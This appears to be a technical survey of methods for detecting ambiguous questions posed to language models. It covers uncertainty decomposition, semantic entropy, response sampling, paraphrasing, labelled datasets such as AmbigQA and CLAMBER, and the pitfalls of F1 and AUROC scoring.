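# Detecting Ambiguous Questions by Rephrasing and Extending Them

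## Ambiguous questions and uncertain answers

A question is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable interpretations. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question doesn't specify the film, so a person who knew both would probably ask which one was meant. Language models often don't ask and instead answer as if the question had a single meaning, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026). A user who had the other film in mind then gets a wrong name, stated confidently.

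A program that could detect an ambiguous question before answering could ask the user what they meant, answer each interpretation, or state which one it is assuming. One family of methods tries to detect ambiguity by rewriting the question. A rewrite may paraphrase the question, add context, spell out one interpretation, or swap a single word. The method then measures how much the rewrites, or the model's answers to them, differ in meaning.

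Answers can also differ when a question is not ambiguous. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" has one right answer, but a small model may never have learned it and may give several different names if asked ten times. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell this case from the snake question. Asking the user to clarify would help with the snake question but not with this one, because the model lacks a fact that the user can't be expected to supply.

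Answers can also differ without conflicting. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Where is the Colosseum?" The answer to the first is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the user means. For the second, Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. The paper defines a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation.

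### Measuring uncertainty and splitting it in two

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The answer distribution is the list of possible answers with the probability of each. Entropy condenses that list into one number:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the answer, p(y) is the probability of a particular answer y, and entropy is measured in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a 90/10 split between two answers gives 0.469 bits. "Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" should count as one answer. Entropy computed after grouping answers by meaning is called semantic entropy.

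A model's entropy is 1 bit whether it answers Holloway half the time and Johansson half the time or splits its answers evenly between two names for Mowgli. The number is right in both cases, but no one can tell from it what to do next.

The usual terms for the difference, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, come from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model does not know. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first with "Who is the president of this country?" and the second with "What is 2+3?" Even a model that knows everything about politics can't settle the president question until someone names the country and the date, while a model that is unsure about 2+3 only needs to learn arithmetic. Formally,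 the paper takes aleatoric uncertainty to be the entropy of the true answer distribution, which a perfectly informed model would match.

The two kinds are less independent in practice than their definitions suggest. A model whose training data covers only the 2016 film will answer "Johansson" every time, with an entropy near zero, even though the question is still just as ambiguous. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that a question is clear. Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for what the question itself permits and "model ambiguity" for what a given model can answer.

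To separate the two sources, a method needs something besides the answers to the original question, and rewrites provide it. Let Z be the rewrite, chosen at random from some set, and let Y be the model's answer to it. Then

H(Y) = I(Y;Z) + E[H(Y|Z)]

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. On the right, E[H(Y|Z)] is the within-rewrite term, the entropy of the answers to a single rewrite, averaged over the rewrites. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the between-rewrite term, the part of the pooled entropy that comes from different rewrites getting different answers. It measures how much knowing the rewrite helps in predicting the answer.

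Suppose there are two equally likely rewrites of the snake question, one naming the 1967 film and one the 2016 film. The model answers the first with Holloway 90% of the time and Johansson 10% of the time, and it answers the second the other way round. Pooled, each name gets (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%, so the pooled entropy is 1 bit. With the rewrite fixed, the split is 90/10 in both cases, and its entropy is

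−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The within-rewrite term is therefore 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits come from differences between the rewrites, so naming the film removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty.

If a model splits 50/50 between the same two names for both rewrites of the Mowgli question, the pooled entropy is again 1 bit. The answers to each rewrite also have an entropy of 1 bit, so the within-rewrite term accounts for all of the pooled entropy and the between-rewrite term is zero. Rewriting the question doesn't change the answers, as one would expect if the model is missing a fact.

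The identity follows from the definition of mutual information, so it holds for any set of rewrites, but whether the between-rewrite term reflects ambiguity depends on what the rewrites do. If both rewrites of the snake question were paraphrases such as "Who was the voice of the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", both would still be ambiguous. The model might then split its answers 50/50 on each, and the between-rewrite term would be zero even though the original question is ambiguous. The term can also be positive for a clear question, because a model that is guessing about Mowgli may guess differently when the wording changes.

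The between-rewrite term cannot exceed the entropy of the choice of rewrite, so with two rewrites it is at most 1 bit, however many interpretations the question has. Estimating the split also requires more than one answer per rewrite. A single answer shows no variation, so the within-rewrite term comes out as zero and all the disagreement appears to lie between rewrites.

Hou and colleagues borrowed this split from work on ensembles, where several separately trained models answer the same question and Z is the model. There, disagreement between models represents epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy within each model represents aleatoric uncertainty. Using clarified questions in place of models reverses the two labels. Hou and colleagues treat the between-rewrite term as an approximation of the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous input. They treat the within-rewrite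 term as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if the ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concede that this reading departs from the traditional definition. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, give the same identity but call the two parts "input-induced" and "remaining" uncertainty, which seem to be safer terms.

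### Where the labelled questions come from

Testing any of this requires questions that people have already sorted into ambiguous and unambiguous, which is a matter of judgement. The detection prompt in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) defines an unambiguous question as one that "cannot be reasonably interpreted in multiple ways", so the classification depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Three test sets recur in this field, and they differ in which questions they count as ambiguous.

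*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is the most widely used dataset of ambiguous questions. It starts from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found more than one, the question counted as ambiguous, and they wrote a minimally edited version of it for each answer. Two workers did this independently for each development and test question, and a third checked and merged their work. Each training question had only one worker and no check. A little over half of the development and test questions were ambiguous.

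Ambiguity has several sources. In a sample of 100 items, 39% involved an unclear reference to an event and 23% an unclear reference to a person or thing, like the two football players named Clay Matthews. Min and colleagues remark that in many cases the ambiguity shows only after research on Wikipedia. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot ambiguous questions from the wording alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label. The classifier is old by now, but any detector that works from the question alone can find the two Harry Potter dates only if its underlying model already contains them.

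The labels are also noisy. When Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two independent workers, the overlap was 60.8 on a scale of 100. It was 89.0 between validated lists and the researchers' own on a sample of 50. Later researchers have objected to particular labels. AmbigQA counts "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because the workers listed versions from different years. Tang and colleagues reply that "latest" has one answer and that adding a year changes the question. Lee and colleagues found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flag as ambiguous but their own criterion classes as unambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and its listed answers are a peak, a state and a country that all contain the same tree. A perfect detector would lose marks on such items, so scores on AmbigQA probably understate what detectors can do,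 though nobody has measured by how much.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of queries. It has about 12,000 in eight categories, most of them adapted from existing datasets, including AmbigQA. Some queries contain words or names with several meanings, some contain pronouns that could refer to either of two people, and others leave out who, when, where or some other detail ("Suggest me some gifts for my mother"). GPT-4 wrote the queries or proposed the labels for some of the sources. Five language experts then validated the data, and when two of the researchers rechecked 400 items, they judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

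Two of the eight categories fit awkwardly with the definition of ambiguity used so far: classification puzzles whose examples support conflicting rules, and questions about invented things. CLAMBER counts "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?" as ambiguous because the animal does not exist and no model can have learned about it. This is much closer to the Mowgli case than to the snake. Questions about invented things make up 684 of the roughly 5,800 ambiguous queries, about 12%, and a method that perfectly separated ambiguity from ignorance would be marked wrong on them.

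AmbiEnt, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, contains 1,645 pairs of sentences rather than questions. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "John and Anna are married" contradicts the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but leaves it open if it means only that each of them is married. A pair is ambiguous when different interpretations lead to different labels, as they do for 35.2% of the pairs.

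The researchers wrote or selected 142 of the pairs themselves. An earlier OpenAI model generated the rest, two linguistics students annotated each of those, and one of the researchers reconciled the two annotations. The team then ran a check that the other two sets lack. Nine crowdworkers labelled each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers labelled versions that spelled out one interpretation, agreement rose to 0.67. This is good evidence that the pairs are ambiguous and that the workers had disagreed mainly because they read the sentences differently.

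### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each question a score, such as the between-rewrite term, and label the question ambiguous if the score passes a threshold. Accuracy is the share of questions labeled correctly. On a balanced set, where half the questions are ambiguous, guessing gets 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CLAMBER, GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of the time, averaged 54.25% across four prompt styles.

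F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are truly ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous questions that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 has a serious weakness as a measure of ambiguity detection, because a detector can score fairly well without looking at the question. On a set of 50 ambiguous and 50 unambiguous questions, a detector that always answers "ambiguous" has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. In general, if a share p of the questions is ambiguous, this detector's F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is about 52% on the full AmbiEnt set.

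Published results fall near this line. One variant that Lee, Yoon and Lee tested on AmbigQA had an F1 of 67.77 but ranked ambiguous questions above unambiguous ones no better than chance. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline on CLAMBER with an F1 of 67.3 and an accuracy of 52.2%. On a balanced set, those figures imply that the baseline flagged about 96% of all questions.

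F1 is also calculated in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues compute an F1 for the ambiguous class and another for the unambiguous class, then average the two, weighted by class size. The always-ambiguous detector then gets 66.7% on the ambiguous class and 0% on the unambiguous one, which averages to 33.3%. Llama2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, shows this pattern on CLAMBER's pronoun questions in one setting, with an accuracy of 50.00 and an F1 of 33.33. The results table in *Semantic Volume* appears to mix the two formulas. Its figures for prompted models match CLAMBER's weighted averages, but the 67.3 can only be an ordinary F1, so much of the apparent gap between them comes from the different formulas. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the F1 of each class separately.

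AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. A detector that gives every question the same score also gets 0.5, since every comparison is a tie, even though it can get 66.7% on F1. AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold, so anyone building a real system still has to choose one.

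By this measure, simply asking a model whether a question is ambiguous can work very badly. Chen and colleagues asked three open models about AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached. The models had 4 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score, and the AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.545.

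## Sampling several answers to the same question

Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous gave results close to guessing. An older approach, response sampling, draws several answers to the unaltered question and measures how much they differ. Researchers first used it to predict wrong answers and later tried using it to detect ambiguity. Because it doesn't rewrite the question, it is the obvious baseline for methods that do.

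### From ten answers to one number

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, and the result is called the greedy answer. At higher temperatures, the model picks less probable words more often. Most of the studies below sample ten answers per question.

Suppose a model answers "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" ten times. It gives "Sterling Holloway" four times, "It was Sterling Holloway" twice, "Scarlett Johansson" three times and "Sebastian Cabot" once. Cabot voiced the panther in the 1967 film, so that answer is wrong for both films.

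The next step is to group answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the standard test, which puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A much smaller model judges this by reading each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything that could entail "The capital of France is Paris". The researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the test was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. The ten snake answers fall into groups of six, three and one.

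Semantic entropy then treats each group as a single answer:

p(c) = Σ p(s), summed over the answers s in group c

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the groups

Kuhn and colleagues take p(s) from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Many commercial models don't reveal these, and the usual substitute is the share of samples in each group. For the snake answers that gives

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits.

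Without grouping, the two ways of naming Holloway would count as different answers, and the difference in wording alone would raise the entropy by half a bit, to 1.846 bits.

Implementations with the same name can differ. The sampling estimate printed in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages −log p(c) over the groups. If that average counts each group once, regardless of size, the snake answers score (0.737 + 1.737 + 3.322)/3 = 1.932 bits instead of 1.295, because rare answers get far too much weight.

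Two simpler scores come from Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. Both measure agreement, so a low value means more uncertainty:

repetition = (samples that match the greedy answer) / (all samples)

diversity = 1 − (number of different answers) / (all samples)

If the greedy answer is "Sterling Holloway", repetition is 6/10 = 0.6 and diversity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The name "diversity" is confusing because the score falls as the answers become more diverse. Cole and colleagues compared the text of the answers, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, without grouping them by meaning. "It was Sterling Holloway" would therefore not match "Sterling Holloway", and repetition would be 0.4 and diversity 0.6. They also tried using a model to judge whether answers were equivalent, but this didn't meaningfully improve the results.

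Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on cases that don't suit one. If a model names "Olympia" in one answer and "Greece" in another, the two are neither the same nor unrelated. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, therefore built a score from degrees of agreement. It starts with a matrix W that has one row and one column per answer. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1 for how far two answers agree, averaged over both directions. D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of W, and I is the identity matrix. The score is

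L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ), where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L

With yes-or-no agreement, U is the number of groups. The six Holloway answers form a block of ones in W, and dividing by the row sums makes each entry 1/6. That block has one eigenvalue of 1 and five of 0, so L has one eigenvalue of 0 and five of 1, and the group adds 1 to U. The other two groups also add 1 each, so U = 3. If answers in different groups agree to a degree of 0.1 instead of 0, the row sums become 6.4, 3.7 and 1.9, and U drops to 6/6.4 + 3/3.7 + 1/1.9 = 2.27, or a little over two meanings. U can be computed from the text of the answers alone, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) still includes it among the measures it compares.

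The four scores sometimes rank sets of answers differently. The table gives the scores for some other possible sets of ten answers, grouped by meaning. In each set, the greedy answer is the largest group, or one of two equal groups.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy (bits) | Repetition | Diversity | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3 |
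| 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 |

The even split is more uncertain than the 8–1–1 set when measured by entropy or repetition, but less uncertain when measured by diversity or the eigenvalue score. With yes-or-no agreement, the last two measures count the different answers and ignore how often each one occurs. This matters for detecting ambiguity because an even split between two names is what one would hope for from a model that knows both films, while 8–1–1 looks more like one answer and two mistakes.

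### Knowing when not to answer

Cole and colleagues ran the early experiment that connected these scores to ambiguity. They drew ten samples at temperature 0.5 from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, to learn when it should abstain, meaning decline to answer. The prompt contained six worked examples. The three ambiguous ones gave an interpretation of the question before the answer, so the model could do the same. The samples could then vary in interpretation as well as in answer, which makes the method something of a hybrid between response sampling and rewriting.

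An answer counted as correct if it was right for any listed interpretation. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so it doesn't directly measure how well a method finds ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, AUROC was 0.821 for repetition, 0.767 for diversity and 0.731 for the probability the model gave its own answer. When the system had to be right at least 80% of the time, it could answer 26.2% of the questions using repetition and 17.4% using the model's probability.

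On questions labelled unambiguous, the model's own probability did about as well as repetition, with an AUROC of 0.843 against 0.830, so sampling helped mostly on ambiguous questions. Sampling had an even larger advantage for Flan-PaLM, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, which could answer 52.9% of AmbigQA at the 80% standard using repetition, compared with 27.3% using its own probability.

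Cole and colleagues' scores were less useful for detecting ambiguity. When they used the scores to predict AmbigQA's labels, the best result was 58% accuracy on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. The two findings are compatible because a system can treat disagreement as a reason to withhold an answer whatever caused it, but needs to know the cause to decide whether to ask the user something.

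They attributed the poor result to nearly every query being somewhat ambiguous. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but someone who lives in the host country may want to know the cities. They concluded that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the query. This is plausible, and the noisy AmbigQA labels probably made the result worse, but there is also a mathematical obstacle that better labels would not remove.

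### Different causes, identical answers

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that answers can differ because the question is ambiguous. Their example is the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The answer could be 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season. Their scores measure total uncertainty and do not separate this kind of disagreement from ignorance.

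A proof that no score of this type can separate them came from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Let p be the model's distribution over answers that differ in meaning, and let p* be the true distribution. They define total uncertainty as the sum of two parts:

total = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The aleatoric part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* log₂(p*/p), measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero only when the two match.

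When a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that splits evenly between two names for the actor who voiced Mowgli gives the right name at most half the probability, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues could only bound how often that happens, and the bound depends on the model being good on average. Still, the two results explain why semantic entropy predicts errors well on ordinary trivia.

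Both guarantees no longer hold once a question may have more than one right answer. For any model distribution p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true distribution is also p. If the only right answer is instead the one with the lowest probability in p, the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of that probability, which is at least log₂ K. Any score computed from p has the same value in both cases.

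For the ten snake answers, p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If those are the true proportions, the model's epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty, H(p*), is 1.295 bits. If the only right answer is the name the model gave once in ten tries, its epistemic uncertainty is 3.32 bits and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0. Since p is the same in both cases, it can't be used on its own to measure either kind of uncertainty.

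The proposition covers only functions of the probabilities, not methods that use the question or the wording of the answers. It proves that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. If real models tended to scatter their answers when guessing and split them cleanly between interpretations when a question is ambiguous, the shape of the distribution could still be a useful clue.

Tomov and colleagues tested the scores on questions whose true answer distributions they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia states each correct answer. They used 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They drew 30 answers per question from each of six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then measured how often, in a pair of questions, the one with the higher score also had the higher epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 0.5.

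Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the paper treats as having one answer each. It scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on the MAQA questions and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the AmbigQA questions. The paper calls these lower scores "near-random", which is fair for MAQA and a little harsh for AmbigQA. For the questions with the most evenly spread true answers, many scores ranked questions worse than chance, so high entropy was a sign that the model could answer correctly.

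In Google's Gemma 3, the only model family compared at different sizes, the problem got worse as the models grew. From 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often haven't learned the answers, so their responses vary and the entropy does reflect a lack of knowledge. A larger model is more likely to have learned several correct answers and to vary among them.

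These experiments are less direct evidence about ambiguity than the paper's subtitle suggests. The researchers deliberately studied questions that would have several right answers even after clarification, and reworded each to ask for just one, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" and "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct under the same interpretation, so the fire question isn't ambiguous by the definition in the previous section. Wikipedia counts are also a doubtful guide to what a user has in mind. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of questions or on these counts, and it covers both the snake question and the fire triangle question.

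### When the model always picks the same interpretation

Response sampling also misses the ambiguity when a model says "Holloway" every time, because its answers look the same as answers to a clear question. This seems to be common in models trained to follow instructions. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of these models' answers fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were right. Versions without this training gave more varied answers and matched the true distributions better. People mostly use instruction-trained models, although the models tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

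Sampling can miss a second interpretation even if the model sometimes answers according to it. If the model answers "Johansson" 5% of the time, the chance that none of ten samples is "Johansson" is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Drawing 50 samples cuts this to 8% but takes five times as much computation. Raising the temperature might produce "Johansson" more often, but it would also produce wrong names more often.

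In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (June 2026) tested how well the spread of a model's answers detects ambiguity. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and tested each measure of spread on its own against AmbigQA's labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, semantic entropy and the number of different answers each had an AUROC of 0.54. The other models showed the same pattern.

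A simple classifier trained on activations from a middle layer of the model did much better, reaching 0.73. The activations therefore contained some information about ambiguity, or at least about what AmbigQA's workers labelled ambiguous, that was almost absent from the spread of the model's answers.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues mainly wanted to predict wrong answers. They found that uncertainty scores track errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, so they trained a separate ambiguity predictor and used its output to adjust the error prediction. They measured how well the system chose which answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With semantic entropy as the only score, the adjustment raised the result for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA from 0.421 to 0.513. With all six scores combined, the gain was much smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571.

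Knowing about ambiguity may not explain these gains. Supplying the true AmbigQA labels raised semantic entropy's result only to 0.471, less than the predicted labels did. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, where another model had supplied the ambiguity labels. One weak score rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but fell to 0.196 with the assigned labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but a predictor that beats the labels it learned from by this much has probably also picked up signs that an answer is wrong. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report results, which they acknowledge could inflate the scores.

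Tomov and colleagues mention a contrary result from Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy and consistency remained good guides to a model's uncertainty on questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues note that the models in that study had to list all the valid answers instead of giving a single one. A model that knows three answers can then produce the same list every time, so variation between lists is a better sign of ignorance than variation between single answers.

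### Getting more out of the answers

*Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) uses the same change of task to detect ambiguity. The researchers gave the model a passage containing the relevant facts and asked it to list every plausible answer. They repeated this several times and counted how often each answer appeared. A random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees, then used the counts to classify the question as ambiguous or unambiguous. They trained it on hundreds of cases made by reshuffling only six labelled examples.

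The classifier relies on valid alternative answers recurring across samples more often than mistakes do. A model with the right passages will repeatedly name both Dami Im and Simon & Garfunkel when asked who the original artist of "Sound of Silence" is, because two different works have nearly the same title. When asked who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in *The Sound of Music*, it may occasionally make the mistake of naming Rodgers or Hammerstein, who wrote the musical. Plain entropy rises in both cases, but the classifier can learn to ignore rare answers.

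With Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, the classifier was 64.6% accurate on ASQA, a dataset built from AmbigQA, and 70.8% accurate on Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short stories. A simple entropy threshold on the same lists of answers was 61.6% and 62.0% accurate. Repetition and diversity stayed between 47% and 52%.

The ASQA result is weaker than it looks. The precision, recall and accuracy that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 58% of the questions were ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would be right about 58% of the time. The method's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.6% when a search system supplied the passages, as it would have to in real use. The paper calls this a slight decline because F1 hardly changed. But recall had risen to 94.7%, so the method was calling almost everything ambiguous, which F1 does not penalise. The Abg-CoQA result is more convincing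 because only about half of those questions were ambiguous.

Supplying the facts removes much of the ignorance that would otherwise look like ambiguity, and asking for a list makes the model more likely to mention Johansson even if it would normally say only "Holloway". Both changes help with the two limits of response sampling by changing the task. The classifier still uses only counts, however, so the proof applies to it. If a model makes the same mistake consistently, the mistake will look like a second interpretation. Shi and colleagues accept that their method needs a model that can answer the questions accurately.

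Another way around the proof is to read the explanations in the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some of the model's answers name Robert Borden, with the explanation that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen, with the explanation that he took office in July. The counts alone could equally well come from guessing, but the explanations show that the model has the facts right and that its answers vary because the question doesn't specify a part of 1920.

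The method draws ten answers to each question and keeps only questions whose entropy is above a threshold. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads the question with all ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. The proof does not cover the use of this information, so the method could in principle distinguish the snake question from the Mowgli question. It will work best when the answers include reasons, because with ten names alone the second model would have little to use besides the question and its own knowledge.

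To check the verdicts, Nan and colleagues clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. Clarification should lower the entropy much more when the question is ambiguous than when the model lacks knowledge. They did not compare the verdicts with AmbigQA's labels, which they considered too subjective and a poor guide to what is ambiguous for a particular model.

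The differences were in the expected direction but modest. For GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 42.1% on questions that the second model classified as ambiguous and by 30.2% on those where it attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the figures were 27.7% and 23.7%. When Llama3-8B both answered the questions and then diagnosed the disagreement, the AmbigQA figures were 27.7% and 21.4%.

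A 30% fall is surprisingly large for questions whose only problem is supposed to be missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues suggest that the clarifications helped the model understand the questions. Some of the verdicts may also be wrong, and without reliable labels there is no way to tell how many. The test also doesn't show whether the ten answers helped the second model, which could have judged some questions ambiguous just by reading them.

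This is still the better reply to the proof because it uses evidence that the counts leave out. But it doesn't help when a model always answers "Holloway". Its ten answers then have zero entropy, so the question never exceeds the threshold and never reaches the second model.

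## Rephrasing the question without changing its meaning

Rephrasing the question may reveal ambiguity that sampling repeated answers to the original wording misses. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts uncertainty measures by what they vary: response sampling varies the output, ensembles vary the model's parameters, and paraphrasing varies the input.

A language model, often the same one that will answer the question, writes several paraphrases of it. The answering model responds to each paraphrase, and a program measures how well the answers agree. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered no and gave that answer a probability of 92%. When the researchers tried four paraphrases, such as "Is it likely that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar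 does?", it answered yes to two and no to two.

One possible score is the fraction of paraphrases whose answer matches the answer to the original question, here 2/4 = 0.5. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) instead uses the probability that two phrasings of a problem get the same prediction. The five versions of the Jay-Z question form ten pairs, four of which have matching answers, so this score is 0.4.

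The Jay-Z question has one interpretation and one right answer. The disagreement is a sign that GPT-3's answer is unreliable, which is what researchers designed these methods to detect. The main experiments below test whether agreement predicts correct answers, and none tests it against labels for ambiguity.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) compares four prompts for rewriting a question. "Reword" replaces words with synonyms, "rephrase" also changes the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the whole question, and "expansion" makes it longer and more detailed. Expansion is closer to a query extension than to a true paraphrase. In a question about which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, for example, expansion added a mention of enzyme secretion. The right answer is saliva, but two wrong options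 begin with "Enzymes", so the added detail could mislead a model.

The model answers at temperature 0, so the same wording always gets the same answer. If T(x) is a random rewrite of question x, f is the model and A is its most common answer, the confidence score is

p_A(x) = P(f(T(x)) = A)

The researchers estimated this from ten rewrites, so seven matching answers give a confidence of 0.7.

It isn't obvious why counting answers in this way should give a sensible probability. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let m be the model's margin in favour of A. The model's own probability for A is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and at temperature 0 it picks A whenever m is positive. Suppose a rewrite shifts the margin by a random amount ε. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean 0 and scale 1, then

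P(m + ε > 0) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The share of rewrites that get answer A therefore equals the model's own probability for A. With m = 1, both are 73%. If the rewrites shift the margin twice as much, the share falls to 62%, and if they shift it half as much, it rises to 88%, so the score depends partly on how drastic the rewrites are. Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with the expansion prompt and found that the shifts were roughly logistic, as assumed.

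Paraphrasing would then be a way to recover probabilities that commercial models don't reveal. But p_A would only estimate one of the model's answer probabilities, and Tomov and colleagues proved that these can't be used to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance.

The tests used three open models from 2023 and three sets of multiple-choice science questions. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted good calibration, meaning that a model with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, rewording reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.258 to 0.120. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.5 to 0.846.

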